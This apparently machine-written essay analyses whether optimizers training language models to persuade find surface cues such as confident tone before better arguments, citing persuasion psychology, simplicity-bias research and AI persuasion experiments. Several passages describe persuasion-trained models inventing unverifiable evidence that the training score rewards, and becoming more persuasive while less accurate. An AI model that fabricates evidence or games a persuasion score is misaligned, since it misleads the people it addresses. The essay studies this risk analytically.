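# Are surface cues easier for an optimizer to find than better arguments?

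## What is optimized, and what separates a surface cue from an argument

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write messages that change what people believe, and developers can train them to do it better. The usual training score is how far a message moves readers towards its position. A model can raise that score by sounding more convincing or by giving better reasons. It matters which of these the model learns first and which raises the score more, because either can produce the same score.

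An invented case shows the difference. A town is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on Mill Road, and a resident receives one of three messages:

- Plain: "The council should probably lower the limit on Mill Road. Slower traffic tends to be safer, and it would make the street quieter."
- Polished: "The council must lower the limit on Mill Road now. Slower traffic is safer, and it will make the street quieter along all 640 metres of it."
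- Better reasoned: "The council should probably lower the limit on Mill Road. When the town did this on Station Road, injuries fell, while on similar streets with the old limit they stayed about the same."

The polished message gives the same two reasons as the plain one. It drops the hedges and adds the length of the street, which has no bearing on whether slower traffic is safer. Confidence and specificity are surface cues here, meaning features of how a message is presented that a writer can change without improving its reasons. The third message keeps the hesitant tone but raises argument quality, which is how well the reasons and evidence in a message support its conclusion. Its comparison with similar streets helps rule out that injuries were falling all over town anyway. Argument quality also depends on facts outside the text, since the same words would not support the conclusion if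 the town had never changed the limit on Station Road.

### How an optimizer works on messages

An optimizer is any process that changes messages, or the model writing them, to raise a score, which here is a persuasion metric. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a typical one. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect was the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation. The receiver of a message is whoever it is meant to persuade, which in many training set-ups is a language model.

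Best-of-k selection is a kind of optimizer that chooses among a model's drafts without changing the model. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and used them to train a reward model, which learns from past reactions to predict how well a new message will score. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in one study and 20 in the next, and the participant received only the one with the highest predicted score.

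The gain from this procedure depends on how much the candidates differ. If their predicted scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 about 1.9, so extra candidates soon add little. The size of the standard deviation matters more. Selecting from twenty near-identical drafts gains almost nothing. Selection helped less with models that companies had already trained heavily, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that these models' replies vary less.

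Reinforcement learning changes the writing model itself, making it more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), for example, a small model from Meta's Llama family learned to persuade a larger Llama model that played the receiver. In one of the two training methods used there, the persuader writes several messages for the same prompt, and each message gets a score *s* from the receiver's reaction. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage,

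A = (s − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and adjusts the model's weights so that the words of a message with a positive advantage become more probable in that context, and the words of a message with a negative advantage less so. Over many rounds the model drifts towards whatever tends to beat its own average.

In both procedures, the optimizer has only the score to guide it. Suppose the polished message and the better-reasoned one each move residents four points further than the plain one. Both then have the same score in the training data. A reward model may learn that messages without "probably" do well, or that messages with a comparison do well, and either pattern is good enough if it predicts the score. Reinforcement learning distinguishes even less, because it applies one advantage to every word of a message, including both the irrelevant measurement and the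 decisive fact.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, describe scores that arrive only at the end of a conversation as "sparse and uninformative about which conversational moves drove success". To address this, they measure a simulated receiver's internal state at every turn, which gives the optimizer a better idea of when that state changed. But they still measure only the receiver, and don't independently check whether the argument was good.

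### Features that carry over from topic to topic

A feature is topic-general if an optimizer can raise it in the same way, and with a similar effect, on every topic. It is topic-specific if its content has to be found separately for each one. *Style Versus Substance* (Sparks and Areni, 2008) includes a clear example of each. Sparks and Areni gave 118 business students a written testimonial for a fictitious computer scanner, and varied both how sure the speaker sounded and how good the scanner was. To make the speaker sound unsure, they inserted 6 tag questions ("isn't it?"), 12 hedges, 18 verbal hesitations such as "you know" and 12 such as "um". In the strong arguments, the scanner took 5 to 10 seconds per document, cost less than $200 and had a five-year warranty; in the weak ones, it took 5 to 10 minutes, cost $300 and had a 30-day warranty. Anyone could insert the same 48 items into a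 message about a speed limit, but the arguments about the scanner would be of no use there.

Hedging is also low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers or settings are enough to adjust it. Hedges per hundred words would capture most of it. Being low-dimensional is different from being topic-general, although confident tone seems to be both. A graceful prose style may help on every topic and still consist of thousands of separate choices about rhythm, order and vocabulary. The Station Road comparison is about as low-dimensional as a feature can be, since a message either includes it or doesn't, but it is useless on other topics.

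A topic-general feature can be edited in the same way across topics and has a similar effect in each, but a feature may meet only one of these conditions. Deleting "probably" is the same edit in a message about speed limits and in one about vaccines, but only experiments can show whether it has a similar effect on both. There is reason not to assume that it does. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured rhetorical features in four collections of argumentative texts and found that some associations with persuasion recurred across the collections, while others varied with the topic and the side taken. The statistical argument that optimizers find surface cues first draws on both conditions, so a cue that is easy to adjust but unreliable in its effects would give it only partial support.

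### Why specificity is the awkward case

Tone and confidence are fairly clearly matters of presentation, but specificity is harder to classify because a precise figure can be either decoration or evidence. The 640 metres of Mill Road are decoration. By contrast, the best-known materials in persuasion research include an argument for a compulsory final exam for university students, which says that grades rose by 31% at a university that introduced one and by only 8% at comparable universities without one. Replacing those figures with "grades improved" would remove most of the reason to believe the conclusion.

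Replacing the precise phrase with a vague one in this way tests whether the precision supports the conclusion. The test requires understanding the argument, so it can't be done by measuring wording alone. The index of Gong and colleagues scores texts on 15 dimensions, built from 55 smaller features that word lists and simple rules can detect. It groups specificity and evidence under the appeal to reason and treats style separately. Numbers, named sources and named people or places all raise a text's evidence score. Gong and colleagues state that the scores do not establish whether a claim is true, an inference valid or an argument good. A measure that counts numbers would treat the 640 metres and the 31% the same way.

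The same ambiguity affects claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, since it counts accurate and inaccurate claims alike. An experimenter can avoid the problem by holding precision constant, as in the scanner testimonial, where "5 to 10 minutes" is exactly as specific as "5 to 10 seconds". An optimizer working on real messages doesn't have that control. If its messages become more specific and its score rises, the gain could come from a surface cue or a better argument, and someone has to check what the added details contributed to tell which.

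### How psychologists draw the line

Psychologists have studied a related distinction since the 1970s. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) proposes that attitudes change by two routes. On the central route, people think carefully about the information relevant to the issue. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive source, without examining the reasons. How much people engage in careful thinking, which the paper calls elaboration, depends on their motivation (does the issue affect me?) and ability (do I have the time and knowledge to judge?). The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and cues become relatively more important as elaboration falls. The model also predicts that attitudes changed by the central route last longer, resist counter-persuasion better and are a better guide to behaviour.

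In a classic study, *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983), undergraduates read a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments and with either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. Argument quality had more effect on students who had reason to care about the product, and the endorser had more effect on those who had none.

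The psychologists' terms do not correspond exactly to surface cue and argument quality, because they describe what part of a message does for a particular reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty may weigh the reasons, while a teenager who does not smoke may just notice that there are twenty and take the number as a good sign. The same list is therefore an argument for one reader and a cue for the other, and adding an item could raise the score in either role.

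Style can also affect attitudes in more than one way. In the scanner experiment, the confident speaker produced more favourable attitudes than the hesitant one (4.50 against 3.74 on a seven-point scale), both among students who had five minutes to read and among those who had 20 seconds. With 20 seconds, style affected attitudes by changing what students thought of the speaker, as the model would predict for a cue. With five minutes, the hesitations also distracted students from the arguments. Students who read the hesitant version listed an average of 1.41 thoughts about the arguments, against 3.53 for the confident version, although both versions gave the same reasons. An optimizer that removes hesitations may therefore make a good argument more persuasive without improving the argument itself.

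A harder problem is how this research establishes argument quality. Petty and Cacioppo pretest a set of arguments by asking people to think carefully about them. The arguments count as strong if the resulting thoughts are mostly favourable, and weak if they are mostly unfavourable. Each new topic needs new arguments and a new pretest. O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, objects that this defines quality by its observed effects rather than by an independent standard. The finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers is then close to true by definition. Using this definition to study an optimizer would settle the question in advance, because any change that persuaded attentive readers would count as a better argument.

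An independent standard is possible, though *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) points out that no single detailed standard is generally accepted. O'Keefe thinks people can usually agree that one argument is better than another even where they disagree about the theory. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) applied such a standard to the eighteen arguments about the university exam. Two judges asked a fixed set of critical questions about each argument, such as whether an effect had other plausible explanations. The answers were unfavourable in 3% of cases for the strong arguments and 25% for the weak ones, so the pretests had picked out arguments that were in fact better.

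Readers are less dependable than that result suggests. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) showed that pretested materials mix up how well an argument supports its claim with how desirable the claimed outcome is. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* therefore included an experiment that held desirability constant and planted flaws in the support. In one version, a university's grades had risen after it introduced the exam, but it had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The flaws made no measurable difference to attitudes, even among students who would have to sit the exam, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts listed mentioned the flaws. With 60 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the near-absence of such thoughts suggests that few participants noticed the flaws, and an optimizer gains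 nothing by repairing flaws that readers don't notice.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that persuasive models rely on surface cues may mean that an optimizer finds cues sooner than better arguments, that cues account for most of the gain in persuasiveness, or that persuasion by cues is manipulative. The question of what is easier to find concerns the first two claims, and one can be true without the other. For example, a training run might remove hedges within its first hundred updates and gain one point, then learn over the next ten thousand to add comparisons like the one with Station Road and gain five more. The optimizer would have found cues first, but they would account for only a sixth of the total gain. Someone who stopped the run at update 200 would have seen only cues and might well have concluded that there was nothing else to find.

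Calling the use of surface cues manipulative requires a separate argument. O'Keefe holds that relying on cues is often reasonable, because nobody can examine every issue closely, experts tend to know more than others, and being fallible doesn't make a rule of thumb irrational. Plain reasoning can also be dishonest. If the writer made up the injuries on Station Road, the better-reasoned message would mislead the residents of Mill Road without using any surface cues.

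## The case that optimizers find surface cues first

Machine learning works best on tasks that finish quickly and produce a lot of feedback. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that persuasion is such a task. A persuasive conversation takes minutes or hours. Even if developers wait several days before asking what the person now believes, the result is much easier to learn from than one that takes years to appear. Developers can also start by training a model to imitate skilled human persuaders, and the attitude a person expresses during the conversation is an early sign of how it is going.

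Barnes was comparing persuasion with correct explanation. To train a persuasive model, developers only have to ask people whether they changed their minds. To train a model that explains things correctly, they need experts to check the content. Within persuasion, too, reactions are easier to collect than checks on the reasoning, so a persuasion metric usually consists of reactions alone.

The argument that an optimizer would find tone first depends on how many topics the same cue is useful for, not on plentiful feedback, which doesn't explain the order. The argument works even if surface cues are weak. Barnes gave a reason to expect weak cues: evolution should have left people without easy ways for strangers to manipulate them.

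### One tone, many arguments

Suppose an optimizer has N reactions, spread evenly over K topics. Every message has a tone, so all N reactions help show whether a confident tone works, but only the N/K reactions to messages about Mill Road help show whether the comparison with Station Road works.

The difference in precision is easy to calculate. Let half the messages have a feature and half lack it, and let σ be the standard deviation of readers' final ratings. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate, is then

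- for a cue used on every topic: 2σ / √N
- for one topic's argument: 2σ / √(N/K)

The standard error for an argument that applies to one topic is √K times larger than for a cue that applies to all K topics. Hackenburg and colleagues collected training data from 56,283 conversations on 707 issues, which suggests realistic numbers. With 56,000 reactions spread evenly over 700 topics, each topic has 80 reactions. If the standard deviation is 25 points on the 100-point scale, the standard error is about 0.2 points for the cue and 5.6 points for the argument. A cue worth half a point would be about 2.4 standard errors above zero. An argument would need an effect of about 13 points to stand out as clearly on its own topic.

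The same factor of √K determines how fast an optimizer improves the score, even when there is no noise. Let one setting, t, control the tone on every topic, and let K separate settings, s₁ to s_K, control the argument on each topic. Raising t by one unit adds *a* points on every topic, while raising an argument setting by one unit adds *b* points on its own topic. The average score across topics is

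score = a·t + (b/K)·(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K), plus a constant.

Gradient ascent, the basic method for training neural networks to raise a score, moves each setting in proportion to how strongly the score responds to it. The tone setting moves by an amount proportional to *a*, and each unit of movement is worth *a*, so the gain is proportional to a². Each argument setting moves by an amount proportional to b/K, and each unit is worth b/K to the average, so it contributes b²/K². Together the K argument settings contribute b²/K. The two gains are equal when a² = b²/K, or

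b = a√K.

With 700 topics, √K is about 26, so a cue worth 0.5 points improves the score as fast as 700 arguments, one for each topic, worth 13 points each. Thirteen points is more than an entire conversation achieved in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which moved people by 9.4 points on average.

Choosing among several candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose the optimizer tries ten equally good arguments on one topic, and each gets eight of the 80 reactions. Luck alone will make the best-looking one appear about 14 points better than the average of the ten. If it tries ten equally good tones across all topics, with 5,600 reactions each, the luckiest will appear only about half a point better. An optimizer that picks the candidate with the best results will therefore often choose the wrong argument, but will rarely be far wrong about tone.

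### What the 13 points depend on

This illustrative calculation mainly assumes that all topics get the same number of reactions, that arguments are independent (learning what works on one topic reveals nothing about another), and that effects add up linearly. The standard deviation of 25 points is also an assumption, but it affects only the standard errors and cancels out of the break-even rule. The independence assumption matters most. Critics of the argument reply that skill at arguing carries over from topic to topic. If they are right, it benefits from pooling just as tone does.

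Tone's pooling advantage also depends on the number of topics. The first round of conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues covered only ten issues, and with that many, a half-point cue breaks even with arguments worth 1.6 points. A campaign that optimizes messages about a single ballot measure has K = 1, so tone has no pooling advantage. The argument applies best to a general-purpose persuader with a little data on each of many subjects.

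The speed calculation also assumes plain gradient ascent. Adam, a widely used training method, rescales the steps for each setting separately, so settings with weak gradients get relatively larger steps. In the extreme case where every setting moves by the same amount at each step, the tone setting gains *a* and the argument settings together gain *b*, so the number of topics no longer affects the comparison. The difference in standard errors would remain, since no training method can make up for missing reactions.

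### When a complex feature is worth its cost

So far, tone and argument have each been a ready-made setting. A real reward model has to learn to detect a feature before it can use it, and some features are harder to detect than others. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, analyse this by treating learning as data compression. Imagine sending someone the correct labels for a set of examples in as few bits as possible. You could first send a model that predicts the labels, and then send the corrections it needs. The total length is

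model cost + N × misfit,

where N is the number of examples, the model cost is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the misfit is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions make necessary. An ideal learner chooses the model with the smallest total. It pays the model cost once and the misfit on every example, so it uses a simple feature when data are scarce and switches to a more accurate, complex one when there are more than

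N* = extra model cost of the complex feature / misfit it saves per example.

In one of the paper's test cases, a model has to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's shape always gives the right answer, while its colour agrees with the right answer 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per image, and one that has mastered shape leaves none. If shape took 1,000 more bits to describe than colour (an invented figure), the learner would switch from colour to shape at 1,000 / 0.81, or about 1,230 images. A more reliable shortcut delays the switch. If colour were right 90% of the time, for example, shape would save only 0.47 bits per image, and the learner would switch at about 2,130 images.

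Marty and colleagues trained small networks on varying numbers of such images and recorded when the networks switched from one feature to another. Across configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, while the ideal learner would switch at once. To estimate a feature's model cost, the researchers trained networks on that feature alone and added up the excess error the networks made before mastering it. In practice, then, a simple feature is one that a network learns quickly. Researchers could measure this for tone and argument quality too, instead of assuming that tone is simpler.

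Persuasion data are much noisier than labelled digits. With the standard deviation of 25 points assumed earlier, knowing whether a message contains an argument worth 5 points saves only about 0.007 bits per reaction. If describing what makes that argument work took ten bits, the switch would come at about 1,400 reactions on that one topic, far more than the 80 available. The half-point cue saves even less per reaction, but it saves about four bits over all 56,000 reactions. An argument worth 13 points also saves about four bits over its 80 reactions, so the break-even rule still holds when both features take the same number of bits to describe. Four bits is so little that the half-point cue may not be worth learning either, but a two-point cue would save about 65 bits.

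More data favour the complex feature, but in persuasion the extra data must be on the same topics. A new topic with 80 reactions also adds a new argument to describe, so the optimizer gets no closer to the switching point for any of the arguments.

The more complex feature isn't always the better reason, either. In another test by Marty and colleagues, the digit's shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time. Each image also carried one of 100 random pixel patterns, which showed how to read the colour. The networks used shape when they had a moderate amount of data and memorized the patterns when they had a large amount. A persuasion optimizer with enough data might likewise move from tone to complex patterns in which anecdotes work on which readers, without improving its arguments.

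All of these networks started from random weights. A language model is pretrained on a vast number of arguments before anyone trains it to persuade, and Marty and colleagues suggest that such pretraining makes complex features easier to learn. The extra difficulty of learning about arguments may therefore be much smaller for a language model than these experiments imply.

### What networks learn first

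Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple predictive features before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration. It used artificial datasets in which several features of differing complexity each predicted the label perfectly. One straight cut separated the two classes along the simple feature, but along the complex ones the classes alternated in five or more bands, so a network needed at least four cuts.

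To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples and checked whether the predictions changed. In a test with 249 complex features and one simple one, shuffling all the complex features had no effect on the network's performance, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to guessing. Larger image-recognition networks, trained on pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, also relied entirely on the simpler feature, the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it was trained on the vehicles alone.

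The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so it gave the right answer at most 95% of the time, and left the complex features fully predictive. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 5% of new examples wrong. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the complex features and made no errors.

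The formula for N* may reconcile this result with the finding that networks switch to the complex feature as data grow. When both features are perfect, the complex one saves no bits, so N* is infinite and the network never has to switch. In the noisy version, the simple feature is uninformative for 10% of the examples, so the complex features save about 0.1 bits per example. N* is then about ten times the number of extra bits needed to describe the more complex model, and the training sets may have been smaller than that.

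If the confident messages in a reward model's training data also tend to be the well-argued ones, the model can predict reactions from confidence alone and gain little by learning anything about the arguments. An optimizer that uses this reward model will make messages sound more confident, including those that have no good argument.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated examples from two hidden features and made one more available by amplifying its signal. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was the worse predictor. This bias was stronger in deeper networks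 and relatively weak in networks without nonlinear processing.

In a version with images, Hermann and colleagues made a feature more available by enlarging the object that carried it. Text may have an equivalent, since a confident tone can show in every sentence of a message, while the Station Road comparison takes up only one. If a network more easily detects features that are spread over a whole text, tone has an advantage that doesn't depend on the number of topics. They did not test this on text, so it remains a conjecture.

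More recent work examines how frequency and complexity together determine what a network learns. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, consider a network that has to handle a mixture of tasks with room for only a limited number of features. They prove that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × variance in the outcome that the feature explains.

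A complex task spreads its variance over many features, so most of them have low utility and a small network leaves them out. The variance a feature explains grows with the square of its effect. A cue with effect a that works on every topic therefore has utility proportional to a², and an argument with effect b that works on one topic in K has utility proportional to b²/K. The two are again equal when b = a√K. This comparison goes slightly beyond the theorem, because Huang and colleagues assume that different tasks share no features.

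They tested the prediction on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks and then on language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. For the second test, they inserted two invented tasks into the ordinary training text of OLMo, a family of open models, at frequencies from roughly a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. One task was to compare arbitrary symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of modular addition. The models learned frequent tasks before rare ones, and only the larger models learned the rarest tasks that any model learned.

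The reason was that, in a small model, updates from common tasks overwrote what a rare example had taught before the next rare example arrived. A larger model could learn the common tasks so well that they stopped producing strong updates, which let what it learned from rare examples accumulate. Models also learned the rare task less well when the same number of rare examples came in widely separated clumps. For persuasion, this supports the claim that cues come first but gives less support to the claim that they account for most of the final gain. A large model may learn the common cues early and still be able to learn arguments that are useful on only one topic. Today's leading models are also much larger than any in this experiment.

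How strong does a rare feature have to be to come first? The answer depends on the network. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, analysed a two-layer image-recognition network. They proved that it learns a feature found in only a share α of the examples before a weaker feature found in all of them if

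α^(1/3) × strength of the rare feature > strength of the common feature.

If strength here corresponds to the effect on readers, an argument that is useful on one topic in 700 needs to be about nine times as strong as the cue to break even with it, compared with 26 times under the square-root rule. For the half-point cue, that means an argument worth 4.4 points instead of 13. Both results favor features that recur across topics, but they differ by a factor of three on the size of the advantage, and neither network closely resembles a language model learning to persuade. The 13-point figure is therefore much less certain than the direction of the effect.

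### How much one topic can teach about another

Between a feature that is fully shared and one that is fully separate, there are many intermediate cases. Baxter (1998), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, gives a formula that covers the whole range. In Baxter's model, a network learns n related tasks using a shared part, with W adjustable weights, and a small separate part for each task, with k weights. For a given level of accuracy, the number of examples it needs per task is at most of the order of

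k + W/n.

Examples from every task help the network learn the shared part, but only a task's own examples help it learn that task's separate part. Suppose the shared part has 70,000 weights and each task has 20 of its own. If we ignore constants, a network that learns one task alone may need about 70,000 examples. With 700 tasks, it needs about 120 per task, 100 for the shared part and 20 for the separate part. Adding more tasks reduces the 100 further but leaves the 20 unchanged.

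If the tasks share everything, the number of examples needed per task is inversely proportional to the number of tasks. This is roughly the case for a surface cue that works everywhere. If the tasks share nothing, the network needs as many examples for each one as it would if it were learning that task alone, which is what the pooling calculation assumed for arguments. Arguments may well lie in between. Checking whether a comparison rules out other explanations could be shared across topics, while knowing that injuries fell on Station Road applies to only one.

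Baxter's result is an upper bound, so it guarantees that a certain number of examples is enough but doesn't show that fewer would fail. It also concerns supervised learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, and Baxter notes that the theory has little bearing on reinforcement learning.

### From recognizing arguments to writing them

The network experiments and Baxter's bound concern models that recognize features in existing examples. A reward model does this, so simplicity bias could plausibly affect what it learns about persuasive messages. The model that writes the messages, however, has to produce a good argument before it can be rewarded for one.

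Arguments could be even harder to find if they rarely appear in the drafts being compared. Suppose a useful argument about Mill Road turns up in one draft out of a hundred. An optimizer that generates 20 drafts has only an 18% chance of producing it at least once. If half the drafts are hedged and half are confident, almost every set of 20 will contain both. Reinforcement learning that compares each draft with its group's average has the same limitation, because it can't reward a feature that no draft contains. It also can't reward a feature that every draft contains to the same degree. A capable model might use the same decent argument in every draft, which would leave mainly differences in tone to reward.

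The evidence on whether drafts differ more in manner than in reasons is indirect. *BODHI* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with related models trained by distillation (learning from another model's outputs). All four reinforcement-learning models produced continuations that were less varied in meaning, and in three of them variety in meaning fell by more than variety in sentence structure. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on the diversity of language models' output, reports a similar result from five text-generation tasks, in which training models to follow instructions tended to make their vocabulary more varied but their syntax and meaning less varied.

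By contrast, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that training on human preferences increased the variety of meaning among outputs that met a quality standard, compared with the original models. The trained models' good outputs were more repetitive, but there were so many more of them that the total variety still rose. This could help a best-of-k optimizer, because useless drafts don't improve its choice, however varied they are.

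*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring variety in reasons because it counts distinct factual claims. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics and extracted 70 million claims from the answers. Every model's claims were less varied than those in a modest sample of web search results, and larger models' claims were less varied than smaller models'. However, variety has increased over the past three years, and it also increased when models could draw on retrieved web pages. Because the requests differed, the results do not show how much a model's claims vary when it answers the same request repeatedly.

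*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested forcing drafts to differ in meaning during reinforcement learning on summarization and school mathematics. This produced better models than ordinary sampling did, and the advantage grew from minimal with 5 drafts per prompt to substantial with 50. Ordinary sampling had apparently left useful differences in content unexplored, at least on these tasks.

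These studies do not compare tone with reasons in persuasive messages, and sentence structure is only a rough stand-in for tone. They suggest, however, that what an optimizer finds depends partly on how its developers generate the drafts. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructions such as to present evidence or to tell a story varied between conversations, but the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions. The researchers note that this gave the reward model less variety to choose from, and they expect choosing among replies written under different instructions to work better.

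## The case that better arguments are just as easy to reach

The calculation with 700 topics gave every topic its own argument setting, as if a model had to discover each argument from readers' reactions. But a pretrained language model was already trained on arguments about speed limits, vaccines, taxes and most other things people disagree about, and it can produce many of them on request. Further training only has to make the model more likely to use the best ones, and a single habit, such as bringing the most relevant evidence, could do that on every topic at once.

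On this view, the content of a good argument is still topic-specific, but the setting that an optimizer adjusts is topic-general.

### One habit instead of 700 arguments

Let h be the strength of the habit. Raising h by one unit adds b₁ points on the first topic, b₂ on the second, and so on, since evidence helps more on some topics than on others. With t as the tone setting and *a* as its effect, the average score is

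score = a·t + B·h, plus a constant,

where B is the average of b₁ to b_K. Under gradient ascent, the two gains are now proportional to a² and B², so they are equal when

B = a.

The factor of √K has disappeared, so a habit only needs to be worth half a point on average to be as easy to find as a half-point cue. Separate arguments would each need to be worth 13 points.

Noise also no longer gives tone an advantage. If half of the 56,000 messages show the habit, the standard error of its average effect is about 0.2 points, the same as for tone. If the habit's effect also varies between topics, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error for predicting its average effect on new topics rises only to about 0.3 points. In Baxter's formula for the examples needed per task, k + W/n, pretraining would reduce k, the part needed to learn what is specific to each topic.

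The habit need not work everywhere. If it adds b points on a share p of the topics and nothing on the rest, B equals p·b, and the break-even rule becomes

b = a / p.

If the habit works on half of the topics (p = 1/2), it has to add one point where it works to match a cue that adds half a point on every topic. If it works on one topic in twenty (p = 1/20), it has to add 10 points. With 700 topics, a shared habit is a better route than separate settings for each topic if it works on more than about one topic in 26. The number of topics therefore matters much less than the share of them on which the model has a good argument to make.

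This argument assumes that the habit of citing evidence is as easy to strengthen as a confident tone. Dropping "probably" takes no understanding of the subject, while picking the most relevant evidence means comparing several candidates. But a one-sentence instruction is enough to make a modern model cite more evidence, which suggests that training wouldn't have to build the habit from nothing.

### What the model and its readers have to supply

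The shared habit improves arguments only if the model has learned good arguments and can tell them from weak ones, and if receivers respond better to the good ones. These conditions are easiest to meet on a familiar topic, such as whether towns in general should lower their speed limits. Researchers have published many studies of speed and injuries, and a model's training data will include both the studies and criticisms of them. The model can therefore recall a comparison with similar streets and choose it over a bare before-and-after figure. It is less certain that readers will reward that choice, since few of the students in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* seem to have noticed the planted flaws.

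The model fails the first condition in the Mill Road case. The injury figures for Station Road may exist only in the council's records. A model with a strong habit of giving evidence could cite general studies instead, which still give the conclusion some support, or it could make up the figures. Residents who can't check the figures would respond the same way to an invented comparison as to a real one, so the optimizer would reward both equally.

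The same setting can thus raise argument quality on one topic and only the appearance of evidence on another. Nothing leads an optimizer that adjusts the setting for all topics at once to treat the two cases differently. If invented evidence persuades as well as real evidence, the habit keeps its full value of B, so the algebra still holds even though the arguments get no better.

### Stafford's reading of the persuasion experiments

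In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford argues that evidence and argument were the "crucial ingredient" in two large experiments, the one by Hackenburg and colleagues and another by Lin and colleagues. In both, models talked to people about elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to rely on facts were more persuasive than models told to use techniques from the psychology of persuasion, and conversations with more information persuaded more, whatever strategy the instructions called for. Tailoring messages to the individual added little. Stafford concludes that there are no magic words that persuade people, and that it is good news for human rationality that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments.

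The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues supports this better than the one by Lin and colleagues. An automated analysis of the US conversations in Lin's study found that politeness and evidence were among the models' most frequent strategies. But the researchers had told the models to make a respectful, argument-based case, as Stafford acknowledges, and how often a model uses a strategy doesn't show how well it works. Hackenburg and colleagues related the amount of information to the size of the effect, although a conversation can contain many claims without containing a good argument.

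Stafford also reports a result that fits the optimistic reading less well. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, but inaccuracy itself was unrelated to persuasive effect, and telling models to persuade regardless of the truth didn't make them more persuasive. Stafford likens this to bullshit in the philosophers' sense, which is speech that someone chooses for how it sounds, whether or not it is true. Within a single conversation, offering evidence made the models more persuasive whether or not the evidence was true.

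Stafford considers a pessimistic future in which each political side uses whatever facts suit it and invents the rest. He doubts that facts would lose all their value, because people would come to distrust models that kept misleading them. Neither experiment tested this prediction, which is about repeated use. Both also measured existing models, so they provide evidence about what persuades people, but only indirect evidence about what an optimizer would find first.

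### Debating strategies that evolved in a tournament

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing a shared setting directly. In its method, DebateQD, two language models read the same short story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. A third model from the same family, which never sees the story, picks the winner. Each debater follows a strategy, a short written instruction such as "You use logical deduction to win debates". Debaters apply the same strategy to every question, so strategies are general across topics by design.

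The tournament began with 35 strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the worse half of each family dropped out and a language model wrote variations on the survivors. One family, made up of deliberately poor tactics, lost its best members instead. Reedi and colleagues ran the tournament with two scoring rules. Under persuasion-based optimization, a strategy scored by winning, whichever answer it defended. Under truth-based optimization, two strategies formed a team and scored when the judge picked the correct answer.

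The researchers then compared the judge's accuracy on the training questions with its accuracy on new ones. The largest difference between truth-based and persuasion-based optimization was 13.94 percentage points, for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) with three training questions. Accuracy on new questions was 11.67 points lower than on the training questions after truth-based optimization, and 2.27 points higher after persuasion-based optimization. With 100 training questions, the difference for the same model was about 0.6 points. Persuasion-based optimization did better in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions. Reedi, in *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, a thesis on the same experiments, counts eight of the twelve as statistically significant.

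One would expect a small gap in performance between training questions and new ones from a general skill at arguing, but also from a surface cue such as claiming to be an expert, which a debater can do on any story.

The judge's accuracy is better evidence. When both debaters use the same strategy, skilled argument should help the right answer more than the wrong one, whereas a surface cue should help both equally. In one condition, Reedi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.892 between how often a strategy won and how accurate the judge was on new questions. But this figure includes every family of strategies, even the one the researchers bred to argue badly, and a cluster of bad strategies can produce a high correlation even if the good ones hardly differ.

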